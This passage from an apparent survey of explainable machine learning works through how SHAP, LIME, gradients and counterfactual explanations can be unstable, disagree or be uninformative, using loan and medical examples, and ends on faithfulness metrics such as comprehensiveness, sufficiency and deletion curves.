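SHAP starts from the average output, 1/4. Half of the people with a job also have savings, so the average output for people with a job, *v*(job), is 1/2. Likewise, *v*(savings) is 1/2. With both known, the output is 1. If the job comes first, it adds 1/4 and savings then add 1/2. If savings come first, they add 1/4 and the job then adds 1/2. Each feature therefore adds 3/8 on average, and together they add 3/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 1/4.

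A linear model fitted to the four inputs with equal weights gives a different result. (Ribeiro and colleagues print their linear model without a constant term, but this fit needs one.) The best fit is

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = −1/4 + ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂

It gives each feature a weight of 1/2. It predicts 3/4 for (1, 1), where the model outputs 1, and it is also off by 1/4 on each of the other three inputs. No linear formula can do better overall, because the effect of a job depends on whether she has savings.

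The simplest test is to remove one feature at a time. Removing either the job or the savings lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature has an effect of 1.

| Number for each feature | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| 3/8 | If someone learns her two facts in random order, how much does this one raise the expected output on average? |
| 1/2 | Across all four kinds of applicant, how much higher is the average output with this feature than without it? |
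| 1 | How far would her own output fall if she lost this feature and kept the other? |

All three numbers are correct. If the applicant is thinking of leaving her job before the loan is final, she needs the third number, and she could lose the loan if she relies on 3/8 instead. Someone who wants to divide the credit for the approval can't use the third number, because the two effects add up to 2 while the output is 1.

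Each method's settings can also change what it measures. Suppose that switching off a feature multiplies a copy's weight in LIME by a number *q* between 0 and 1. If LIME samples all four copies equally often, each feature's coefficient is 1/(1 + *q*). With a very wide kernel, *q* is 1 and the coefficient is 1/2. When *q* is 1/10, the coefficient is 10/11. As the kernel narrows further, the coefficient approaches 1, which is the effect of removing a single feature.

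In SHAP, the background data play this role. Compared with someone who has neither a job nor savings, the applicant gets 1/2 for each. Compared with someone who has savings but no job, she gets 1 for the job and 0 for the savings, and the reverse if that person has a job but no savings. Compared with someone who has both, she gets 0 for each. Averaged over these four comparisons, each gets 3/8. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that marginal SHAP values are always an average of this kind over the background records. A bank that used only approved customers as its background would therefore report that neither her job nor her savings contributed anything.

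### Running the same method again

LIME samples its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to recognise malignant breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on a single case, with 1,000 copies each time, and listed the top five features from each run. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists.

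Agreement was much lower for a neural network that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 24 hours of intensive-care records. The network had 600 inputs, counting each measurement at each hour separately. Across 20 runs, pairs of runs agreed on the top feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another. A doctor who ran the software twice would usually have seen two different leading reasons for the same warning.

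More copies can remove this noise. Zhou and colleagues increased the number until a statistical test indicated that each feature's lead over the next was unlikely to be due to chance. With up to 100,000 copies, every run had the same top three features for each of the two patients. They still warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a network of this kind, so the explanation could be wrong even when every run agrees.

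Generating more copies does not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports a test on German credit records in which a slight change to LIME's kernel width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients, so features that had counted in an applicant's favour now counted against her, or the reverse. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derives such reversals mathematically. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that some widths can set an important feature's coefficient to zero, which removes the feature from the explanation.

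Very narrow kernels are also a problem because they give almost every copy a negligible weight. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained one wine sample at several widths and got zero for every coefficient at the narrowest. They add that the software's default width comes with no justification. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats the choice of width as a trade-off, since a narrower neighbourhood follows the model more closely but gives less stable results.

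SHAP's explanations also vary between runs, partly because the software usually draws a small sample of background records. Hwang and colleagues explained each of a neural network's predictions five times, drawing 100 new background records each time. On a lending dataset of 45,000 people, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96% of runs. Yet even in one of these smaller datasets, two runs shared none of their top three features for an applicant the model had confidently rejected. One run listed the amount of credit, her existing loans and the length of the loan, while the other listed her savings, her current account and her credit history.

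The attributions hardly changed in these experiments. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features had nearly equal attributions, so small fluctuations reordered them. If so, much of the problem comes from presenting near-ties as a ranking. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background with a summary of a few typical records. This made the runs agree, but the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full background. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation answers the intended question.

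*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping the values of a continuous feature into bins changed SHAP values considerably for up to 94% of cases, although the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% and the ranking of features stayed almost the same. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than the binning did. A stability test that measures only the ranking of features, or only the size of their values, can miss the change that matters to the user.

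Deliberately choosing different background data changes Shapley values more than resampling the data does. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) computed Shapley values for the same input and functions under several reasonable baselines and found them "far from interchangeable". For example, treating strongly correlated features as independent changed the values greatly.

### When methods disagree

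Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* to learn how often this affects people who use these tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, so they checked whether the methods listed the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy contributed to the refusal in one explanation and counted against it in another.

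The gradient and the SHAP value can have opposite signs even in a simple model. The scoring rule described earlier gives two points for every $1,000 in an account, so its gradient is +2. For a linear rule, Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP multiplies this weight by the balance's difference from the average. If the average balance is $10,000 and the applicant has $4,000, SHAP gives 2 × (4 − 10) = −12. The SHAP value is negative because she has less money than average, even though more money would raise her score.

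Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. On a network trained to predict COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words the same rank. Sampling noise cannot explain much of this disagreement, because they used enough samples that adding more would hardly have changed the results.

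LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on photographs, where both used the same ready-made super-pixels. On average they shared 95% of their top features, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement depends heavily on the kind of input and how a method divides it up, so a figure from one setting is a poor guide to another.

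In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to decide, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

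Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each depends on its own assumptions about baselines, absent features and neighbourhoods. They want researchers to report those assumptions with the results. That would help an analyst, but the assumptions matter to a loan applicant only if they fit her question. If she asks whether she would still get the loan after losing her job, there is a single correct answer, so a method can be right or wrong about it.

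### Models that agree on the decision

The attribution also depends on which of several good models an organisation uses. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared each pair's SHAP values on test cases that all five models put in the same class. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. The average was 0.676 for two tree models and 0.415 for a tree model and the regression.

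For defendants whom both kinds of model rated as high risk, the leading factor was prior convictions under one tree model and age under the regression. A court that switched from one to the other could give such a defendant the same rating but a different main reason for it. Even when two neural networks agreed on the class, their rankings of factors had a correlation below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

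These results do not show that SHAP describes either model wrongly. The two models only agree on a class, which is a much weaker condition than computing the same function, as networks A and B do. One model may put a defendant's risk at 51% and another at 99%, and both will classify him as high risk. Their outputs may also differ considerably on the mixed records that SHAP creates, in which case their attributions should differ too.

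Some of the gap may also come from the measurement, because Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values with one algorithm for the tree models and another, Kernel SHAP, for the regression. When he used LIME for both on five of the datasets, tree models still agreed more with each other than with the regression, but the difference in correlation shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Even so, an attribution applies only to one model, and a bank should not present it as if any accurate model would have produced the same one.

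### Whether Shapley values measure importance

Some critics object to Shapley values themselves, so better estimates would not satisfy them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) first compares the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values and finds that the two almost never rank features in the same order. It then argues that the exact values are also misleading.

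They define relevance using rules. A rule is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one rule for the input, and irrelevant otherwise.

One function from their second paper outputs 1 when *x*₄ is 1 and exactly two of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are 1. It could describe a medical test that is positive when the sample is valid and shows exactly two of three markers. For a valid sample with all three markers, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the output is 0. The three markers alone guarantee that output, and no other minimal set of features does, so *x*₄ is irrelevant. Yet with all 16 inputs equally likely, *x*₄ has the largest Shapley value of the four features, about 0.17, while each marker gets about −0.12.

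*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such faults are not confined to a few tiny functions. It shows how to construct functions with any number of features above two or three whose Shapley values mislead about relevance in this sense.

A defender of SHAP can accept the proof but reject the conclusion, because Shapley values were never meant to identify which features guarantee an output. The average output of the medical test is 3/16. Learning that the sample is valid doubles this to 3/8, since an invalid sample can never test positive. The three markers then bring the expected output down to 0. The value of 0.17 correctly measures the upward push from validity. On this view, Huang and Marques-Silva have shown that two notions of relevance differ, but have not found an error in either.

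The signs even help in this case, because the positive value shows that validity did not count towards the negative result, but they do not always help. Another of Huang and Marques-Silva's functions could describe a bank that lends only to people who have a job and either savings or a guarantor. Suppose an applicant has a guarantor but no job or savings. The bank would refuse her for lacking a job whether or not she had savings. SHAP still gives her missing savings a value of −0.04, in the same direction as the −0.42 for her missing job, because people without savings get fewer loans on average under this rule.

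The value is correct as an average but would mislead her if she took it as advice. Savings would not get her the loan now, and if she found a job, they would make no difference because she already has a guarantor. The reply therefore justifies the formula but not the common practice of presenting its results as a list of reasons for a decision. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different score, which is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. Computing it requires listing all the rules for an input, which they acknowledge is difficult for complex models.

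## What a user can conclude from a correctly computed explanation

Suppose the bank has chosen suitable background records for SHAP, computed each value exactly, and sent the refused applicant the result. She now has a correct SHAP value for her balance, but she wants to know what the model would do if her balance changed. Whether the value can help her predict this depends on what kind of function the model is.

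### One attribution, two opposite models

With a single feature, the SHAP value is the model's output minus its average output over the baseline points. For the model *f*(*x*) = *x* with baseline points −1 and 1, the baseline average is 0. The output at *x* = 0 is also 0, so the SHAP value there is zero. A user can conclude that the output at this point equals the baseline average, but not that the feature has no influence there, because the output rises by one for every unit added to *x*.

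A user also can't infer from an attribution's sign whether raising the input will raise or lower the output. Suppose a model outputs 0 at its two baseline points, *x* = 0 and *x* = 10, and outputs 9 − *x* between 4 and 6. At *x* = 5 the output is 4, so the attribution is +4, but raising *x* to 6 lowers the output to 3. A second model that outputs 0 at the same baseline points and *x* − 1 between 4 and 6 also has an attribution of +4 at *x* = 5, but raising *x* to 6 raises its output to 5.

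Neither model has to be exotic. A network with three ReLU units can compute either one:

*f*₁(*x*) = 1.25 ReLU(*x*) − 2.25 ReLU(*x* − 4) + 0.25 ReLU(*x* − 6)

*f*₂(*x*) = 0.75 ReLU(*x*) + 0.25 ReLU(*x* − 4) − 2.25 ReLU(*x* − 6)

If *x* is an account balance in thousands of dollars, a customer with $5,000 gets the same explanation from both networks. Saving another $1,000 would help her under *f*₂ and hurt her under *f*₁. The gradient would have distinguished the two networks, because it is −1 for *f*₁ and +1 for *f*₂.

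Such misreadings can occur even when a model's output changes only gradually. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs regression models with two real-valued features in which fixing the first feature settles the prediction, whatever the value of the second, yet the first feature's exact SHAP value is zero. One of these models is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output never changes faster than some fixed rate.

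### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, proves that the problem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions for an input add up to the model's output minus the baseline average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

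When a model has only one feature, completeness alone causes the problem, because it forces every such method to give that feature +4 for both *f*₁ and *f*₂. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, since one can build them by adding one-feature functions like these.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user looks at the attributions and picks between two hypotheses about the model, for example that increasing the balance slightly would raise the score or that it would lower it. Her procedure has two success rates: how often it picks "raise" when that is true, and how often it picks "lower" when that is true. The procedure is useful only if these rates add up to more than 100%, because she could reach 100% without the explanation, either by tossing a coin (50% and 50%) or by always answering "raise" (100% and 0%).

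No procedure can do better than guessing on both of the small networks. The user sees +4 either way, so she must answer "raise" with the same probability *p* in both cases. She is right with probability *p* if the network is *f*₂ and with probability 1 − *p* if it is *f*₁, and these add up to 1. The theorem establishes the same limit for any complete and linear method, provided that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in either way near the input and differ elsewhere by just enough to produce the same attributions. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces meet this condition, and ReLU networks compute such functions.

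The limit applies to several things people commonly want from attributions: how the model behaves near an input, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and what change would get a person a different outcome. The limit does not make the attributions false. An applicant who knows her score and all her SHAP values can still learn a fact about the model, though seldom the one she wanted. If she subtracts the sum of the SHAP values from her score, she gets the model's average score over the background data.

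*VARSHAP* (2025) traces the failure to SHAP's dependence on the model's behaviour far from the input, which can give different attributions to two models that are identical near it. It proposes a local attribution based on variance. Such a method might better answer questions about the model's behaviour near the input, but it would lose the comparison with the average customer that some users want.

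Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about what can happen does not show how often it does. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing at questions of this kind. The networks were ordinary trained ones, so the result is harder to dismiss as a product of hand-built examples.

They recommend choosing the question first and then testing it on the model directly. To find out whether a higher balance helps applicants like this one, the bank can generate many similar applicants, run the model on each with the current and the higher balance, and count how many get the loan in each case. By a standard statistical bound, 18,445 random queries are enough to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, the share of similar applicants who would get the loan, however many features the model has. LIME often uses thousands of evaluations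 for a single explanation, so the direct approach need not take much more computation.

Random queries can also miss small pockets of refusals. If the model refuses people in a pocket that fills one part in 100,000 of the region, 18,445 queries will miss it about 83% of the time. The bank can run these queries, and so can an auditor with access to the model, but the applicant usually can't, so she depends on the bank to ask the question she cares about.

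### Which models does the explanation rule out?

The theorem covers only some attribution methods and one question at a time. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (November 2026 version) examines whether an explanation supports any conclusion at all about the model's behaviour on other inputs. Günther and colleagues answer this by comparing two sets of functions.

The user starts with a class *F* of functions that the model could be, given what she already knows. She may know, for example, that it is a decision tree with at most ten levels. Once she sees the prediction for her own input *x*₀, she can discard every function that gives a different one, leaving the set *F*-predict. The explanation then lets her discard any remaining functions that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves *F*-explain.

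An explanation is trivial if it leaves the user with the same set of possibilities as before. For example, if a bank explained a score of 0.42 by repeating "0.42", the explanation would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't rule anything out.

An explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A reported gradient of zero rules out trees that jump exactly at *x*₀, but moving the jump slightly gives a tree that fits the explanation and behaves the same way on practically every other input. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the lists of outputs that functions in *F*-predict and *F*-explain could produce on a random sample of inputs. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a sample on which functions in *F*-predict could produce some list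 that functions in *F*-explain could not.

Suppose the loan applicant knows that her score is a straight-line function of her balance, and that it is 0.42 at $4,000. Infinitely many lines pass through that point. If the bank also tells her that the gradient is 0.02 per $1,000, only one line fits, and she can work out the score at any balance. Now suppose the function may also have ripples around the line that are too small to matter. A ripple can have any slope at her exact balance, so she can no longer use the gradient to rule out any of the lines.

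A single set of SHAP values can be just as informative when a model has few possible inputs. Networks A and B gave an applicant with both a job and savings an output of 1 and SHAP values of 3/8 each. Suppose she knows that all four combinations of job and savings are equally common and that outputs lie between 0 and 1. Her SHAP values add up to 3/4, which is the difference between her output and the average, so the average must be 1/4 and the four outputs must add up to 1. Her own output is 1, so the other three must be 0, and she now knows the model's output for every combination.

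The standard is weak, because an explanation can pass by restricting the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around *x*₀, as long as there is some chance of drawing an input from that region. An explanation that fails rules out none of the patterns of outputs that were previously possible on a random sample.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues apply the definition to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that covers the input, such as "income below $60,000 and balance below $5,000", together with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision. A weak counterfactual is any input that gets a different decision, and a strong counterfactual is the closest such input.

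| Explanation | Uninformative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both steepness and how fast the slope changes; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP, marginal version | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
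| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a known limit on steepness, if the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

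The proofs of the negative results share one idea. If the model class is rich enough, then for any finite sample of inputs and any outputs the user could not rule out before seeing the explanation, the class contains a function that produces both those outputs and the reported explanation.

This is surprising for SHAP, because SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. It is possible because, apart from the overall average, the marginal version uses only inputs that share at least one exact value with *x*₀. When features are continuous, a random applicant will almost never have exactly the same income as *x*₀. A deep tree can therefore give the sampled applicants any outputs inside tiny boxes around them, keep its outputs the same at the inputs that matter for SHAP, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average.

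This proof assumes continuous features. Many columns in a real loan file contain yes-or-no answers or whole numbers, which applicants often share, so the proof does not directly apply to those columns. The job and savings example shows how different the result can be when there are only a few possible inputs.

A user can't infer from a correct SHAP value how the model behaves on nearby inputs, even when the model is a sum of one-feature trees, where SHAP works exactly as its users hope. In such a model, the SHAP value for age is age's contribution to the score minus its average contribution. That value is right for a 32-year-old, but if the tree for age can have any number of jumps, the contribution at 32 and a half could be anything.

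Correlated features also limit what a user can conclude. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, so every real input lies on the diagonal of a square. SHAP combines feature values from different records, so it evaluates the model off the diagonal. For functions that are constant on the cells of a grid and average zero, a user can then learn nothing from the SHAP values about how the model behaves on real inputs.

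Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. Averaging the SHAP values of a thousand customers, for example, gives no certainty about the next customer. Overlapping anchors are the exception, because two imperfect rules can together identify a region where the decision never changes.

Some of the framework's verdicts depend on how strictly it defines "informative". If an anchor has a precision of 99%, an applicant who satisfies it can expect 99 out of 100 random people who also satisfy it to get the same decision. This is useful to know, but the framework counts it as uninformative on deep trees because any particular people she names could be among the exceptions, so she can't rule anything out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to study conclusions that hold only with high probability.

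An explanation can also be informative and still reveal very little about the model. A tree with ten levels has at most 1,024 leaves. In the proof for weak counterfactuals, such a tree can match any pattern of decisions on 1,023 suitably placed inputs besides *x*₀. Requiring it to fit the counterfactual as well lowers that number only to 1,022. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary for a useful explanation but "by no means sufficient".

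### What a counterfactual guarantees

Counterfactuals have the best and some of the worst results in the table, and the difference lies in how the bank finds them. Wachter and colleagues search for a changed input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ, of [ λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′) ]

Here *y*′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises any gap between that output and the one *x*′ gets, and raising λ makes the penalty as heavy as necessary. The second term keeps *x*′ close to the original input. For the distance, they add up the changes in all features, dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies:

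*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The choice of distance affects the advice. Suppose the deviation is $5,000 for balances and $20,000 for incomes. Raising the balance from $4,000 to $14,000 then counts as a change of 2, while raising income from $50,000 to $80,000 counts as only 1.5. If both changes would get the applicant the loan, the method returns the $30,000 rise in income, although she might find it far easier to save $10,000.

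For a complex model, a search like this can stop at a change that is smaller than its immediate neighbours but not the smallest overall. Practical software uses this kind of search, so its counterfactuals are usually weak. The applicant can be sure that a person exactly like her but with exactly $14,000 would get the loan, but if the model belongs to a rich class of functions, she can't conclude anything about a person with $14,001.

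If a counterfactual is strong, the model refuses every applicant who is closer to her than the counterfactual is. Suppose distance is measured in a straight line, with one unit equal to $1,000 of balance, $1,000 of income or one year of age. The $14,000 balance is then 10 units from her. If it is a strong counterfactual, she knows that the model would also refuse a 35-year-old with a $9,000 balance and the same income. She still does not know whether a $15,000 balance would be enough, because that point is 11 units away and the guarantee covers only points closer than 10.

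Many tools change one feature at a time and report the smallest change that flips the decision. Günther and colleagues show that these counterfactuals are also uninformative for rich model classes, because the search covers only inputs that differ from the applicant's in a single feature, and a random applicant will almost never match one of them. The explanation may still help the applicant herself. If only her balance changes, she knows that no balance between $4,000 and $14,000 will change the decision. But saving takes time, and if she is two years older when she reapplies, her age has changed too and the explanation no longer applies.

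### How a bound on the model helps

The guarantee she wants becomes possible if the bank also tells her how fast the score can change. Suppose the counterfactual applicant's score lies 0.4 above the threshold for approval, and the bank can show that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of distance. Moving away from the counterfactual can then use up the margin of 0.4 only after 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 units. Every point within 4 units gets the same outcome. In general, if *x*ᶜ is the counterfactual, *t* the threshold and *L* the fastest possible rate of change, the safe radius is

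(*f*(*x*ᶜ) − *t*) / *L*

If the applicant's balance reaches $17,000 instead of $14,000 when she is two years older, she is about 3.6 units from the counterfactual and is guaranteed the loan. If she has $14,000 and is five years older, she is 5 units away and might still get the loan, but the bank has not guaranteed it.

She needs the counterfactual's score as well as the bound, because a score only 0.001 above the threshold would give a safe radius of 0.01. Wachter and colleagues' ideal of the smallest change conflicts with the need for a safe radius. When the score is continuous, the closest input that changes the decision lies right at the threshold, where the safe radius shrinks to zero. A person who plans to act on the advice over several years may be better off with a counterfactual that requires a larger change but leaves a margin.

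For a gradient, the bank must limit how fast the slope changes as well as how steep it is. Otherwise the slope could reverse immediately after *x*₀, and the applicant could not be sure that a larger balance would raise her score. Suppose the score is 0.42, the gradient is 0.02 per $1,000, and the slope changes by at most 0.002 for each further $1,000. If the slope stayed constant, raising the balance by $10,000, to $14,000, would add 0.20 to the score. The changing slope can alter that increase by at most half of 0.002 × 10², which is 0.10. The applicant can therefore be sure that her score would be between 0.52 and 0.72.

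### Are these only worst cases?

A practitioner may object that nobody uses the functions in these proofs, because training does not produce networks that change their behaviour in a tiny region of inputs around one applicant so that the explanation misleads her. If trained networks are mostly smooth, the intuitive reading of an explanation will mostly be right.

Günther and colleagues point to some support for this in image classifiers. The gradients of ordinary networks often look like noise, but people can frequently make sense of the gradients of networks trained to withstand small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also have a theorem about average rather than worst cases. But any average depends on how likely we assume each model is, and nobody knows the right probabilities for the networks that banks and hospitals train.

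Experiments with ordinary models are less reassuring. In *We Need Explanation Cards*, Günther and colleagues trained a standard random forest with 20 trees on US census data to predict whether people have a high income. Their plot of the forest's decisions around a correct counterfactual shows that working a few more hours than the counterfactual recommends brings back the unfavourable prediction. In another random forest, trained to detect heart disease, SHAP values for age had opposite signs for patients of almost the same age. A forest's output jumps in a way that a network's does not, so these cases show only that ordinary training can produce such behaviour. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are more relevant to networks.

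Anyone who raises this objection also concedes the main point, because they are relying on information about the network's smoothness that the explanation does not contain. A ReLU network always has a maximum rate of change, but the safe radius depends on how large that rate is. If the rate in the loan example were 50 per unit instead of 0.1, the safe radius would fall from 4 units to 0.008, or $8 of balance. An applicant who receives only the counterfactual can't tell which of these networks the bank uses.

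Günther and colleagues consider explanations a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where a developer can check them by running the model. They object only to relying on explanations alone where mistakes have serious consequences. Their proofs concern tabular data, so they leave open whether the same limits apply to images, text or language models.

### Explanation cards

If the user lacks knowledge about the model, the organisation that runs it can supply that knowledge. Günther and colleagues propose attaching a card to each explanation that states the region where it holds and what the user may conclude from it. The organisation has to work out these limits instead of leaving the user to guess them.

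Günther and colleagues start from what a 32-year-old applicant is likely to assume when the bank tells her that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income from $50,000 to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. In making this plan, she assumes that a higher income and a balance above $14,000 will not count against her, which the researchers call monotonicity. She also assumes that the counterfactual is stable, so that being two years older makes no difference. She may also believe that the same advice would work for people like her, which the researchers call stability around the input.

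On the class of continuous functions, a counterfactual is provably informative if and only if it has at least one of the two forms of stability. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because knowing that every balance above $14,000 works for someone of exactly her age and income covers only a single line of inputs.

The example card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree refused an applicant without savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The card also lists the similar applicants to whom the advice applies, who are aged under 26.5 and have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings.

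Few applicants would have guessed that opening a checking account could make them lose the loan. The advice on a second card, for the census data, has a similarly surprising condition. A person with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is advised to get a master's degree and work at least 32 hours, but this holds only if she stops at the master's. Both conditions look like quirks of the trees rather than sensible policy. Showing these conditions on the card protects the applicant and gives her or a regulator a reason to question the model.

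Günther and colleagues derive these regions directly from the tree. Each decision on the path to a leaf sets a limit on one feature, such as savings above 100 marks, and together the limits form a box in which the output is constant. To find the exact region around the input, they take the box that contains the applicant and keep the part from which the recommended change leads into the counterfactual's box.

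Their card for SHAP shows how much harder an attribution is to interpret. A doctor who sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for heart disease in a 43-year-old patient and about zero in a 53-year-old can't conclude that the model would give the younger patient a higher risk if he were older. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rise with age, but the predicted risk falls when they raise the patient's age and keep everything else fixed. Changing his age also changes the SHAP values of his other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the values for age doesn't show those changes.

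Inferring the effect of age from the SHAP values would be safe in an additive model, where each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the others. Most models are not additive, but they may be nearly so among similar patients. The card therefore takes the 50 patients most like this one, varies the age of each, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction around the SHAP values. The doctor can read the plot as a guide to the effect of age if the two curves lie close together. If they lie far apart, the card includes a warning that the plot does not reflect the prediction.

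Stable SHAP values also limit how much the prediction can vary, since they add up to the score minus a constant. If a score of 0.42 depends on three features, and none of their SHAP values changes by more than 0.02 within a region, the score must stay between 0.36 and 0.48 there. The bank would have to establish that stability separately, because one applicant's SHAP values do not show it.

The models behind these cards are all trees or collections of trees. A neural network has no leaves from which to read a region, so a provider would have to prove a bound on how fast its output can change or test many points. Easily proved bounds can be far too loose to be useful, and tests can miss exceptions. The SHAP card already has this weakness, because its curves come from 50 patients and may not hold for a 51st. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who read the cards draw fewer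 wrong conclusions. A card also describes only the model that produced it, so if the bank retrains its network while the applicant is saving, she will need a new card or a promise that the bank will honour the old one.

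## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Anyone who can run a model can test an explanation of its behaviour by changing the input. If the explanation lists the right features as important, changing them should change the output, and changing the rest should affect it much less. Most faithfulness scores are numerical versions of this test. A program alters the input, runs the model again and compares the outputs, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks right.

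### Removing or keeping the rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for comparing explanations, proposed two scores for rationales. Let *f* be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, *x* the full input and *R* the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone)

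A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the rationale lowers the model's confidence. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original output. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means removing the rationale made the model more confident.

The same rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose the explanation for the applicant with a job and savings, written (1, 1), identifies only feature 1, her job, as important. Removing a feature here means setting it to 0. Because the original output is 1 and all outputs lie between 0 and 1, both scores must lie between 0 and 1.

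| Model | Output for (1, 1) | Output without the job | Output for the job alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both features | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |
| Needs either feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |

Both verdicts are correct. Under the rule that requires both features, her job was necessary for approval but not sufficient. Under the rule that requires only one of them, her job was sufficient but not necessary.

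A rationale consisting of the whole input would always have a sufficiency score of 0, because the model's output would not change, and it would usually score well on comprehensiveness too. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues either cut each rationale to the average length of the rationales people had marked, or averaged the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

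The scores also conflict for trained models. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. Attention did slightly better than a random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487). LIME did best on both, with 0.437 and 0.389, but a test that deletes words slightly favors LIME because it fits its explanation to the effects of deleting words.

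### Deletion curves and infidelity

A deletion curve extends the test to a full ranking of features. The program removes features one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and plots the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply at the start. Suppose an output of 0.9 falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 as three features are removed. Including the starting point, the drops from the original output are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.475. Removing the same features in a worse order might give outputs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with an average drop of 0.3. Other versions report the area under the curve, or reverse the process by restoring pixels to a blurred image, which is called insertion.

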